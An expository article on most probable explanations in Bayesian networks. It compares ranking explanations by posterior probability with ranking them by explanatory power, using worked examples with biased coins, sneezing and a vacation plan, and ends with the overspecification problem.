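# Most probable explanations in probabilistic reasoning systems and how they fail

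## What a most probable explanation is

In probabilistic reasoning, the most probable explanation of a set of observations is the complete state of affairs with the highest probability given those observations. A program that looks for it uses a model of some domain, such as diseases and their symptoms or the parts of a circuit, written as variables with probabilities attached. A user enters what they have observed, and the program chooses values for all the unobserved variables together, so that the whole combination is as probable as possible. Computer scientists worked out the method in the second half of the 1980s, with diagnosis as the main example.

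The method is a mechanical version of abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to whatever would account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who comes down in the morning, finds a plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton in the kitchen, and concludes that a housemate got up for a midnight snack. The conclusion is reasonable because a snack would account for the scene better than the alternatives would. It does not follow logically, since a burglar may have eaten there, and nobody has statistics on such scenes to support it. A new fact can undo such a conclusion. If two people who ended their friendship go jogging together, they have probably made up, unless it turns out that they still have business to settle.

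The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who originated the idea of abduction, used the word for the step of coming up with hypotheses. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, points out that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. Philosophers now mostly use the word for the later step of choosing among existing hypotheses. The textbook rule for that step is to infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither "candidate explanation" nor "best explanation" has a straightforward meaning. The most probable explanation method defines the candidates as the complete states that the model allows, and the best as the most probable of these. Much of the dispute about the method concerns whether "best" can be defined by probability.

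### Worlds, hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A small medical model can introduce the terms. In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, Chajewska and Halpern (1997) discuss a symptom that either of two diseases can cause, one common and one rare. Here, the symptom is a cough and the diseases are A and B. The numbers below are invented.

The model has three yes-or-no variables. A *world* assigns a value to each of them, so there are eight worlds. The *explanandum* is the fact that needs explaining, here the cough. The *observations* are everything the system has observed, which may include more than the explanandum. For example, if the doctor also knew that the patient did not have B, that would be an observation but not part of the explanandum.

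A *Bayesian network* is a compact way to write down the probabilities of all the worlds. It is a directed graph without cycles, with one node per variable and a probability table for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching table entries gives the probability of a world:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

In the example, arrows run from diseases A and B to the cough. The diseases occur independently, with probability 0.10 for A and 0.02 for B. The probability of a cough is 0.01 with neither disease, 0.60 with A alone, 0.90 with B alone and 0.95 with both. These six numbers determine the probabilities of all eight worlds. For example, the world with A, without B and with a cough has probability 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.0588. This is its *prior* probability, its probability before anyone observes anything.

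Once we learn that the patient has a cough, the probabilities of the four worlds without a cough drop to zero. The probabilities of the other four keep their proportions, and dividing each by their total, 0.0857, gives the *posterior* probabilities.

| World (all with a cough) | Prior of the world | Posterior of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 0.0088 | 0.103 |
| A only | 0.0588 | 0.686 |
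| B only | 0.0162 | 0.189 |
| Both | 0.0019 | 0.022 |

A *hypothesis* such as "the patient has A" is usually less specific than a world. It is true in several worlds, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The posterior of hypothesis A is therefore 0.686 + 0.022, or about 0.71, against a prior of 0.10. Bayes' rule gives the same figure without listing worlds. For a hypothesis $h$ and observations $e$,

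$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

When the explanandum is the only observation, as here, the factor $P(e\mid h)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the explanandum given the hypothesis. For A the likelihood is 0.607, so the posterior is 0.607 × 0.10 / 0.0857 = 0.71, as before. Disease B has a higher likelihood, 0.905, because patients with B almost always cough, but its posterior is only 0.21 because so few patients have B.

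### The complete version and the partial version

The *most probable explanation*, or MPE, is the world with the highest posterior probability:

$$\mathrm{MPE}(e)=\arg\max_{w} P(w\mid e),$$

where $w$ ranges over complete worlds and "arg max" means the $w$ at which the maximum occurs. For the coughing patient it is the world with A and without B, at 0.686. The answer includes a verdict on B, whether or not anyone wanted one.

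Often someone does care about only some of the variables. Call these the *target variables* $T$, and let $H$ be the remaining unobserved ones. The *partial MAP* (the letters stand for "maximum a posteriori") is the most probable joint setting of the targets, after adding up over every possible setting of the rest:

$$\arg\max_{t}\sum_{h}P(t,h\mid e).$$

With B as the only target, the sum is 0.21 for "B present" and 0.79 for "B absent", so the partial MAP is "B absent". If $H$ is empty, there is nothing to sum over, and the partial MAP is the MPE.

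The two versions agree about B in the cough example, but they can also disagree. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) gives a case in which Harry starts sneezing in the house of a new acquaintance. The prior probability that he is getting a cold is 0.08, and the prior probability that there is a cat in the house is 0.10. A cat would set off an allergy with probability 0.8. A cold causes sneezing with probability 0.9, as does the allergy, and the model has no other cause of sneezing. Among the worlds made up of cold, cat, allergy and sneezing, the most probable one has no cold, a cat and an allergy. Its posterior is 0.48, just ahead of the world with a cold and no cat, at 0.47. If the only target is the cold, however, the two worlds with both a cold and a cat, one with an allergic reaction and one without,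 also count towards a cold. They add about 0.06, which brings the probability of a cold to 0.52. The MPE therefore contains no cold, even though the partial MAP for that one variable is that Harry has one.

The reversal occurs because the probability of "cold" is split among three worlds, while all the probability of "no cold" is in one. Without a cold, only the cat and the allergy together can produce the sneeze.

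The same problem arises in fault-finding, where an engineer wants to know which components are broken, not the signals on the internal wires. People commonly compute the MPE over all the variables and take the components' states from it, because the MPE is in general much easier to compute than the most probable state of the components alone. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, a paper posted online in 2011, warns that the two are usually different.

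### Belief commitment

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the MPE for Bayesian networks in a 1986 workshop paper, *Distributed Revision of Belief Commitment in Composite Explanations*. He treated it at length in a 1987 journal article, *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, and included it in his 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, whose fifth chapter has the same title as the article. Both papers are largely about algorithms for what Pearl called belief commitment.

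Earlier work on these networks gave each hypothesis a degree of belief that changes smoothly as evidence comes in. Pearl observed that people seldom talk or act like that. A physician explains that a patient has two disorders which, because of some further condition, damaged an organ, and tells this as one story without giving a percentage for each part. John goes to the cupboard for cereal without weighing the chance that there is none. When he finds the cupboard empty, he concludes that Mary finished the cereal at breakfast, and he believes this as firmly as he had believed the cereal was there. A belief commitment is this kind of categorical but tentative acceptance of a whole set of hypotheses that together give the most satisfactory account of the evidence.

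Pearl uses the lottery paradox, due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, to object to the seemingly simpler rule of accepting every statement whose probability is high enough. In a large lottery with one winner, each ticket holder is very unlikely to win, so under this rule we accept "this person will not win" for every holder. Together, these statements contradict the known fact that somebody wins.

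Choosing the more likely value of each variable separately goes wrong in a related way. Pearl's example is a circuit with three inputs whose output is on only if all three inputs are on. The output is off, which is the explanandum, and a further observation shows that the second input is on. The first input, the third, or both must therefore be off. With prior fault probabilities of 0.45 for the first and 0.40 for the third, the posterior probability of being off is 0.672 for the first and 0.597 for the third. Since each is more likely off than on, choosing separately gives the explanation that both are off, which has a posterior of 0.268 and is the least probable of the three possibilities. The MPE is that only the first input is off, with a posterior of 0.403.

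Pearl's rule is to accept a statement exactly when the most probable explanation (MPE) entails it. The accepted statements cannot contradict each other, because they are all true in the same world. However, several of them can change at once. In another of Pearl's examples, a patient has two symptoms out of four, and there are four possible diseases. When the prior probability of the first disease is 0.01, the MPE is that the patient has the second and third diseases. If that prior rises past about 0.08, the MPE switches to the first disease alone, which reverses three of the four verdicts. Pearl thought this resembled the way a minor clue can change a person's whole view of a matter.

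Pearl recommended accepting the most probable explanation only for some purposes. For example, Pearl would not bet $1,000 on anyone to win a lottery, even the person holding dozens of tickets. The rule suits cases where the stakes are unknown or small, where the best explanation is much more probable than the second best, or where someone has to act and every mistake is equally bad.

### One idea under several names

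The literature uses these names inconsistently. Chajewska and Halpern treat the work of Pearl, of Henrion and Druzdzel, and of Solomon Shimony as variants of a single approach because all of them rank explanations by posterior probability. They call it the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, a name they take from Shimony. Shimony (1990), *On Irrelevance and Partial Assignments to Belief Networks*, uses "complete MAPs" for the version that gives every variable a value. The "partial MAPs" of Shimony (1993), *Relevant Explanations*, differ from the partial MAP defined above, in which the user fixes the targets beforehand. Shimony leaves a variable without a value when a test of statistical independence marks it as irrelevant, so different candidate explanations can include different variables.

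Henrion and Druzdzel use the term "scenario-based explanation". A scenario is a path through a tree of events, told as a causal story where possible. Their program lists the few most probable scenarios, not only the most probable one.

More recent authors mostly keep "MPE" for complete worlds but disagree about what "MAP" means. París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020), in *Sum-product networks*, use "MAP" for chosen variables and treat the MPE as a special case, but note that a well-known reference calls these "marginal MAP" and "MAP" respectively. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) uses the terms "marginal MAP" and "MPE". "MAP" alone can therefore refer to chosen variables or complete worlds, and only the formula shows which.

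The partial version is about as old as the complete one. In 1987, Pearl proposed limiting an explanation to a chosen set of variables, maximising over those and summing over the others, which is the formula for the partial MAP.

Chajewska and Halpern remark that Pearl defined the most probable explanation without defining "explanation". The remark is fair in substance but needs a small correction, because the 1987 article applies the word to any assignment of values consistent with the observations. Consistency is a very weak requirement, since even an assignment in which the patient coughs and has neither disease meets it and so counts as an explanation of the cough.

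### Explaining evidence and explaining a program

*A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) distinguishes three kinds of explanation that people ask a diagnostic program for. Explaining the evidence means finding values of the unobserved variables that would account for the observations, such as the disease behind a set of symptoms. Explaining the model means displaying what the network contains, for example that cats commonly cause allergies. Explaining the reasoning means showing how the program got from the observations to its conclusion, or why it failed to reach one the user expected. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) adds the explanation of decisions, which covers whether the user already knows enough to act and what else to find out.

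The MPE explains evidence with a list of values, without the reasoning that connects them. Suppose that Harry, still sneezing, notices small paw prints and then hears a dog bark. The MPE is "dog, cat, allergy, no cold", with a posterior of 0.56. It doesn't include the reasoning that the dog explains the prints, which makes a cat less likely, and therefore makes an allergy less likely and a cold a more likely cause of the sneezing. The bark raises the probability of a cold only to 0.44, so the cat stays in the list.

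Its developers also disagreed about who the list is for. Shimony says in a footnote that "explanation" there means abduction or diagnosis, and doesn't imply that a person is supposed to read the result. A program that interprets a story or an image may need the most probable world only as input to its next step. Henrion and Druzdzel, however, wanted people to read the result. They had asked people to think aloud about problems like Harry's, found that many of them reasoned by comparing a few complete stories, and built their program to present its conclusions to users in that form. Chajewska and Halpern judge the MPE by how well it serves a person who has seen something unexpected and wants to know why it happened.

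## Why ranking by posterior can amount to ranking by prior, shown with a biased coin

A bag holds 100 coins. Ninety-nine of them land heads nine times in ten, and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once, and gets tails. Chajewska and Halpern use this case to argue that the most probable answer to "why tails?" can be a poor explanation.

The two hypotheses are that the coin is one of the 99 biased towards heads and that it is the one biased towards tails. Before the toss, the probability of tails was 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108.

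| | Heads-biased coin | Tails-biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of the hypothesis | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood (probability of tails) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Posterior of the hypothesis | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| Explanatory power | 0.93 | 8.3 |

The last row is new. The *explanatory power* of a hypothesis is its likelihood divided by the probability that the explanandum had before anyone knew it:

$$EP(h,e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e)}.$$

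A value above 1 means that someone who had known the hypothesis beforehand would have expected the explanandum more.

The posterior odds favor the heads-biased coin by 11 to 1, yet the toss lowered its probability from 0.99 to 0.917. Someone who had known that the coin was heads-biased would also have expected tails slightly less, with probability 0.1 instead of 0.108. These two facts always go together, because by Bayes' rule the ratio of posterior to prior equals the explanatory power. Chajewska and Halpern grant that "heads-biased" may be the correct diagnosis, but they don't think it is right to call it an explanation. They say that a hypothesis that the observation makes less probable should cause at least some suspicion.

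The posterior alone doesn't show whether the evidence raised or lowered a hypothesis's probability. A second bag might hold equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing tails 88 times in 100 and the other 8 times in 100. After a toss lands tails, the posterior of the first kind is 0.44 / 0.48, again 0.917. Here the toss raised the hypothesis's probability from 0.5, and its explanatory power is 1.83. A program that reports only the posterior would give 0.917 in both cases.

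### What the candidates contain

Chajewska and Halpern also object more generally that if every candidate explanation includes the explanandum, as Pearl's worlds do, then ranking by posterior "reduces to maximizing the prior of the explanation". They conclude that such a ranking does not reflect how much an explanation raises the probability of the explanandum. Whether that follows depends on what the candidates are.

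If they are complete worlds, the reduction is easy to derive. A world $w$ in which the explanandum $e$ is true already contains $e$, so "$w$ and $e$" is just $w$, and

$$P(w\mid e)=\frac{P(w\text{ and }e)}{P(e)}=\frac{P(w)}{P(e)}.$$

Conditioning on the explanandum rules out the worlds where it is false and divides the priors of the others by the same number, so it can't change their order. The coin model has four worlds, and a toss of tails eliminates two of them. The remaining two have priors of 0.099 (heads-biased coin, tails) and 0.009 (tails-biased coin, tails). Dividing both by their sum, 0.108, gives the posteriors in the table.

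This is convenient for people who write algorithms. Shimony noted in 1993 that it is enough to maximise the prior probability of an assignment, because the evidence is fixed within a given problem and the assignment makes that evidence certain. In *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012) make a similar observation about the whole family of methods, which in effect order explanations by the joint probability of explanation and explanandum. They add that this joint probability alone can't determine how much explanatory power an explanation has.

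Things are different if the candidate is a hypothesis that leaves the explanandum out, such as "the coin is heads-biased". Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(h\mid e)=EP(h,e)\times P(h).$$

For the heads-biased coin this is 0.926 × 0.99 = 0.917, and for the tails-biased coin it is 8.33 × 0.01 = 0.083. The likelihood now affects the ranking because it is part of the explanatory power. A hypothesis with a low prior can outrank one with a high prior if its likelihood is sufficiently higher.

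The likelihood again doesn't affect the ranking if every hypothesis makes the explanandum certain. Then $P(e\mid h)=1$ for every $h$, so the posterior is $P(h)/P(e)$ and ranking by posterior gives the same order as ranking by prior. Fault-finding in circuits often works this way. In Pearl's circuit with three inputs, for example, each possible fault is enough to turn the output off. The same result holds whenever the likelihoods are equal, even if they are less than 1.

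At the other extreme, the priors are equal, so ranking by posterior is the same as ranking by likelihood. If the bag holds 50 coins of each kind and one toss lands tails, the tails-biased kind has a posterior of 0.9 and also the greater explanatory power. Chajewska and Halpern suspect that both measures have seemed acceptable as definitions of a good explanation because they agree in cases like this.

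### How much of the objection survives

The phrase "the prior of the explanation" can refer to two different numbers. One is the prior of the hypothesis, $P(h)$. The other is the prior of the world, which in the coin model is

$$P(h\text{ and }e)=P(h)\,P(e\mid h).$$

The prior of a world already includes the likelihood of the toss. The two worlds consistent with tails have priors of 0.099 and 0.009, a ratio of 11 to 1, which is also the ratio of the posteriors. The priors of the two hypotheses have a ratio of 99 to 1. The two ratios differ by a factor of nine because tails is nine times as probable with the tails-biased coin. Statisticians call this ratio of likelihoods a Bayes factor. On Harold Jeffreys's scale, which Nielsen and colleagues cite, a factor between 3 and 12 is positive support, so one toss of tails is positive support for the tails-biased coin, even though that coin still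 ranks second.

The objection still allows the outcome of the toss to affect which coin ranks first. After two tails in a row, the relevant worlds have priors of 0.0099 and 0.0081, and the heads-biased coin is barely ahead, with a posterior of 0.55. After three, the priors are 0.00099 and 0.00729, and the tails-biased coin leads with a posterior of 0.88. If the ranking used the priors of the hypotheses instead, which are 99 to 1, the heads-biased coin would stay first after any number of tails.

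Ranking worlds leaves out any comparison with the prior probability of the explanandum $e$. Every world that contains $e$ makes it certain, so all such worlds have the same explanatory power, $1/P(e)$. In the coin example this is 9.26, whichever coin the world contains. The ranking therefore does not distinguish a hypothesis that made tails more probable from one that made tails less probable.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, regard this as the main problem with the method. (Pearl also introduced the most probable explanation.) In their example, given that a forest fire occurred, it is nearly certain that there was oxygen in the air. But learning that there was oxygen would barely have raised anyone's expectation of a fire, whereas learning that an arsonist had dropped a lit match would have raised it a lot.

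### Giving up a belief in order to explain it

Knowing the outcome creates a technical obstacle to measuring explanatory power. Anyone who asks why the coin landed tails already knows that it did, so they assign tails a probability of 1. Every hypothesis that is still possible then has a likelihood of 1 and an explanatory power of 1, and conditioning on tails again changes nothing. Halpern and Pearl can write the posterior simply as the probability of the explanation because their probabilities already take the explanandum into account.

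The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors found a way around this problem. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (1980), he argued that an explanation must raise the "belief value" of the explanandum in a non-trivial way, relative to what a particular person knows. He developed the idea in his 1988 book *Knowledge in Flux*. People ask for explanations of things that they know but did not expect, and a good explanation reduces the conflict between the fact and their other beliefs. To measure this reduction, Gärdenfors uses a belief state in which the person no longer believes the explanandum but keeps as many other beliefs as possible. He calls the move to this state *contraction*.

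Contraction belongs to a general theory of changing one's mind, which Gärdenfors developed with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson. *Abduction as belief revision* (Boutilier and Becher, 1995) bases its account of explanation on the same theory. Suppose someone believes that it rained, that rain wets the grass, and therefore that the grass is wet. To give up the last belief, they must also give up at least one of the other two. The theory assumes that some beliefs are more entrenched than others, and that a person gives up the least entrenched first. It sets conditions that a reasonable contraction must meet, but several belief states may meet them.

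Chajewska and Halpern count this as a practical drawback, since a program has to compute something definite. They also point out that the difficulty disappears when the beliefs come from a Bayesian network and a list of observations. The contracted state is then the distribution the network gives when conditioned on every observation except the explanandum. For the coin, this is the state before the toss, when tails had a probability of 0.108. Someone still has to specify which observation is the explanandum. According to *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013), most models don't allow for this and treat every observation as something to explain.

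Write $P^-$ for probabilities in the contracted state. Gärdenfors's rule is that $h$ explains $e$ for a given person if

$$P^-(e\mid h)>P^-(e)$$

and the person isn't already certain of $h$. The tails-biased coin passes easily, at 0.9 against 0.108. The heads-biased coin fails, at 0.1 against 0.108, so under this rule the most probable answer isn't an explanation at all.

How good an explanation is depends on what the listener already knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adapts one of Gärdenfors's examples, in which Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned and she says that she was just in Rome. This is a good answer if Bob didn't know about the trip, but a worse one if he did, or if he knows that it rained in Rome all week. Gärdenfors also lets an explanation contain statistics. If a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer, a close friend probably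 knows that he worked with asbestos for years, but needs to be told that 70% of such workers develop the disease. Someone who knows about this risk but not about Mr. Johansson needs to hear only about his job.

Gärdenfors measured explanatory power by the difference $P^-(e\mid h)-P^-(e)$. Chajewska and Halpern replaced the difference with the ratio given earlier. They argued that raising a probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 is unimpressive, while raising one from 0.000001 to 0.01 is a great achievement, yet the difference is the same in both cases. The ratios are about 1.02 and 10,000.

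The ratio has a problem of its own. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, discuss a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good, which is the logarithm of this same ratio. Einstein's atomic theory explains Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, very well. Now add to the explanandum the fact that American green tree frogs mate from mid-April to mid-August. The ratio stays exactly the same, so the theory gets as much credit for explaining the motion and the frogs together as for explaining the motion alone. Schupbach and Sprenger propose a different measure, which runs from −1 to 1 and moves towards zero when someone adds an irrelevant fact to the explanandum:

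$$\mathcal{E}(e,h)=\frac{P(h\mid e)-P(h\mid \text{not }e)}{P(h\mid e)+P(h\mid \text{not }e)}.$$

It gives the tails-biased coin 0.97 and the heads-biased coin −0.04.

Gärdenfors's measure of explanatory power, the ratio measure, and Schupbach and Sprenger's measure all rank hypotheses about a single explanandum by likelihood, so the choice among them makes no difference. As Halpern and Pearl note about Gärdenfors's measure, $P^-(e)$ is the same for all the candidates, so only the likelihood affects the comparison. The same holds for the other two.

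### What goes wrong with explanatory power alone

Such a ranking has serious faults, and Chajewska and Halpern are as critical of it as they are of the posterior.

The highest score goes to the explanandum itself, joined to almost any other statement. For example, "the coin landed tails and it will rain tomorrow" meets the second half of Gärdenfors's rule because nobody is certain about the rain. It also makes tails certain, so its explanatory power is 1 / 0.108 = 9.26, which beats the 8.33 of the tails-biased coin. One could limit explanations to particular kinds of variable, such as diseases when the explanandum is a symptom, but that restriction would need to be justified. Chajewska and Halpern instead require that the facts in an explanation come causally before the explanandum, which excludes the explanandum itself. Pearl's worlds all tie at 9.26 because each consists of the explanandum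 joined to other facts.

Irrelevant additions cause trouble too. "The coin is tails-biased and today is Tuesday" has an explanatory power of 8.33, the same as "the coin is tails-biased" alone. Schupbach and Sprenger require this of any measure of explanatory power, arguing that a fact that doesn't make the explanandum less surprising shouldn't change the score. A measure of relieved surprise should ignore the day, but a program choosing what to tell its user needs some further reason to leave it out.

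The most damaging fault, at least for diagnosis, is that the ranking takes no account of how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. If the bag held a million coins, still with only one tails-biased, that coin's explanatory power would rise slightly, from 8.3 to 9.0, because tails would be a little more surprising. Its posterior would fall to about nine in a million. In Boutilier and Becher's example, a tanker truck exploding in front of the yard would account for wet grass but is a less reasonable explanation than the sprinkler. Chajewska and Halpern allow an exception: if a trusted expert who knows the answer says that a patient has a rare disease, the rarity no longer matters. The exception doesn't apply to a program that is itself uncertain about the disease.

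### Keeping both numbers

Since each measure leaves out something that the other contains, an obvious idea is to use both. The posterior already does so by multiplying them, and Chajewska and Halpern think that multiplication throws away information. They propose to keep the pair

$$\bigl(EP(h,e),\;P^-(h)\bigr)$$

and to call one explanation at least as good as another only if it is at least as high on both numbers.

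They illustrate this with a somewhat sheltered part of a lawn that is wet in the morning. One explanation is rain, which doesn't always reach that spot, and another is rain with a strong wind. The numbers here are invented. It rains on 30% of nights, and a fifth of those nights are windy. The spot gets wet on 90% of nights with rain and wind, 30% of nights with rain alone and 2% of dry nights, so the overall probability of a wet spot is 0.14.

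| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Explanatory power | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.42 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Rain and wind | 0.06 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.39 |

Rain has the higher prior and rain with wind has the higher explanatory power, so neither is better on both measures. Chajewska and Halpern would have the program show both and let the user decide whether the wind is worth mentioning. The posterior always favours "rain", because rain with wind can never be more probable than rain, even if rain without wind almost never wet that part of the lawn.

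This argument applies only when a shorter explanation competes with a longer one. Pearl's candidates are all equally detailed, so his method would compare "rain and wind", at 0.39, with "rain and no wind", at 0.51. The new ordering agrees with Pearl's for complete worlds, because they all have equal explanatory power and only their priors are left to compare.

Comparing explanations by both explanatory power and prior also handles the irrelevant detail about Tuesday. Adding an irrelevant fact leaves the explanatory power unchanged and lowers the prior, so the shorter explanation is strictly better. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, object that methods of this type often fail to remove irrelevant variables in practice. That criticism is correct for ranking by likelihood alone. For the pair, it is too strong when a fact is completely irrelevant, but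 it has force when a fact is slightly relevant. If a detail raises the likelihood at all, even from 0.42 to 0.421, the longer explanation has more power and a lower prior, so the ordering can no longer put the shorter one first.

A drawback of the proposal is that it leaves a great many pairs of explanations unordered, including the two coins. Chajewska and Halpern suggest that such a wide gap between power and prior might be a sign that the model is wrong, and that perhaps the 0.99 is a mistake. That isn't convincing here, because the 0.99 comes from counting coins, and about one in nine tosses from this bag lands tails. It would be more convincing if the prior were a guess and there had been a long run of tails.

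A second coin example shows how weak the ordering can be. There are four coins, the first two biased towards heads and the other two towards tails. Someone picks one at random and tosses it three times, and it lands heads every time. If explanations can contain "or", the sensible one is "it was the first or the second coin". With biases of nine to one as before, this has an explanatory power of 2.0 and a prior of 0.5. Adding the tails-biased third coin lowers the explanatory power to 1.3 but raises the prior to 0.75, so the ordering ranks neither explanation above the other. Ranking by posterior is worse, because it puts the explanation with the third coin first. Chajewska and Halpern concede that their ordering seems too weak and that more explanations should be comparable. In later work, Halpern and Pearl still saw no obvious way to resolve the tension between explanatory power and probability.

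Anyone who wants a complete ranking has to decide how much each number counts. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, use an idea of Good's, in which a parameter γ sets the weight of an explanation's probability relative to its explanatory gain. One score of this kind is

$$EP(h,e)\times P(h)^{\gamma}.$$

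This measure equals explanatory power when γ = 0 and the posterior when γ = 1. The ranking of the two coins reverses at about γ = 0.48, and nothing in the bag example gives a reason to choose 0.4 over 0.5. Yuan and colleagues instead rank hypotheses by the generalized Bayes factor, which is the factor by which the evidence raises a hypothesis's odds. For the tails-biased coin, it is nine.

### The case for the posterior

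The best argument for ranking by posterior is that it gives the guess that is most often right. If the model's probabilities are correct, the chance that $h$ is true after observing $e$ is $P(h\mid e)$, so no guess is more likely to be right than the hypothesis with the highest posterior.

Suppose we draw a coin from the bag 10,000 times and toss it once each time. On average, 1,080 tosses land tails, 990 of them from heads-biased coins and 90 from the tails-biased one, so "heads-biased" is the better guess even after tails. Over all 10,000 tosses, guessing by posterior is right 9,900 times on average and guessing by likelihood 9,000 times. This is a strong reason to use the posterior for someone who wants to know which coin they are holding, or for a doctor who has to treat the actual disease, though it would take simulations to find out how large the advantage is in bigger models.

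It also addresses the worry that the posterior ignores explanation. Schupbach and Sprenger leave open whether a hypothesis's ability to explain a fact is a reason to believe the hypothesis. On the ratio measure, explanatory power is one of the two factors in the posterior, so the posterior already reflects it. Giving a hypothesis extra credit for explanatory power when deciding what to believe would count the same evidence twice.

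But after a single toss, the person guessing by posterior says "heads-biased" whether the coin landed heads or tails, and would have said the same without looking. The 9,900 guesses are correct because nearly all the coins are heads-biased. "Heads-biased" is a very good answer to "which coin was it?", but it is much less clear that it is an answer to "why did it land tails?"

Some philosophers would say that it can answer both. As Schupbach and Sprenger mention, Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon argued that a hypothesis can, in a sense, explain a fact if it changes the fact's probability, even by lowering it. On that view, "it was one of the ordinary coins, and those land tails one time in ten" is a good explanation of the toss.

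## How a finer description changes the answer, shown with a vacation plan

Given the result of a medical test, someone is healthy with probability 0.8 and has a fatal disease with probability 0.2. The most probable explanation of the result is good health. The person then adds eight equally likely options for next year's holiday to the model, each possible only if they are healthy. Each world with good health and one of the holidays has probability 0.1. The world with the disease still has probability 0.2, so the fatal disease is now the most probable explanation.

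Chajewska and Halpern take this example from Pearl. In the 1987 article, Pearl has ten holidays at 8% each, among them the Bahamas and Afghanistan, and attributes the bad news to being "a hasty daydreamer". Any number of equally likely holidays above four puts the disease first. Four would produce a tie, and with three, each healthy world would be more probable than the disease, at 0.27. The test result and the 0.8 probability of being healthy are the same in every case.

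Pearl's first response was to allow only causal ancestors of the observations in an explanation, meaning variables from which a chain of arrows leads to something observed. This rule excludes next year's holiday, which did not cause the test result. But diseases do cause test results, and Chajewska and Halpern point out that they can be split too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hepatitis has a posterior of 0.6 and a rival disease 0.4. If the model's builder replaces "hepatitis" with "hepatitis A" and "hepatitis B", at 0.3 each, the rival disease becomes the most probable explanation. Doctors have good reasons to tell the two kinds of hepatitis apart, so the split can't be dismissed as irrelevant detail.

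### Mr. Smith's vacation

Shimony devised a version in which the extra detail is itself a cause of the event being explained, and Yuan and colleagues work through it with numbers. Mr. Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. He spends his vacation either at home or on a strenuous hike, and he stays at home with probability 0.1 if he is healthy and 0.8 if he is ill. If he is healthy, he survives with probability 0.99 either way. If he is ill, he survives with probability 0.9 at home but only 0.1 on a hike.

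Multiplying along the network gives the probability of each world. For example, the world in which he is healthy, hikes and survives has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.7128. (The results that Yuan and colleagues print for this world have 0.6336, which doesn't fit the 0.1 chance of staying at home that they state.)

| Health and location | Prior of the combination | Joint probability with survival | Joint probability with death |
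|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hiking | 0.72 | 0.7128 | 0.0072 |
| Healthy, home | 0.08 | 0.0792 | 0.0008 |
| Ill, home | 0.16 | 0.1440 | 0.0160 |
| Ill, hiking | 0.04 | 0.0040 | 0.0360 |
| Total | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

If Mr. Smith comes back alive, the MPE is "healthy, hiking", with a posterior of 0.7128 / 0.94 = 0.76. If he dies, it is "ill, hiking", with a posterior of 0.0360 / 0.06 = 0.60. Both answers are sensible.

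Now suppose there are 100 identical hiking trails and the model's builder enters each as a separate location. The 0.7128 for "healthy, hiking" is then split evenly among 100 worlds, at about 0.0071 each. "Ill, home" still has 0.1440, so it becomes the MPE given survival. The most probable explanation of Mr. Smith's survival now includes illness, even though in both models his survival raises the probability that he was healthy from 0.80 to 0.792 / 0.94 = 0.84.

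The finer description also changes the explanation of his death. The MPE becomes "ill, home", with probability 0.0160, because each world in which he was ill and hiked on a particular trail has a probability of only 0.00036. This time the MPE is probably right that he was ill, which has a posterior of 0.87, but probably wrong that he stayed home, since the posterior of hiking is 0.72. Yuan and colleagues add that staying at home is a poor explanation of an ill man's death, because it makes his death less likely.

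With 100 trails, the MPE is "ill, home" whether Mr. Smith lives or dies. That combination also has the highest prior probability, 0.16. The explanandum doesn't change which hypothesis ranks first, as with a single toss of the coin from the bag, although it did in the model with a single value for hiking.

### Why splitting changes the answer

Let $t$ be a value that someone cares about, such as "healthy", and let $h$ stand for a setting of all the other unobserved variables. The best world containing $t$ has the posterior

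$$\max_h P(t,h\mid e)=P(t\mid e)\times\max_h P(h\mid t,e).$$

The first factor on the right is the posterior of the hypothesis $t$, and the second is the share of that posterior that belongs to its most probable world. Splitting a location into trails doesn't change the first factor but can reduce the second. For "healthy" given survival, the product is 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.76 when hiking is a single value. With 100 trails, staying at home becomes the most probable world, and the product falls to 0.84 × 0.10 = 0.08. For "ill" it is 0.16 × 0.97 = 0.15 in both models, because nearly all of the ill survivors were at home and the finer model doesn't split "home".

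Five trails, rather than 100, are enough to reverse the answer for survival, and three are enough for death. Shimony (1991), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Explanation*, calls this the *overspecification* problem: the explanation has to specify details that don't help explain anything, and specifying them can change the rest of the answer.

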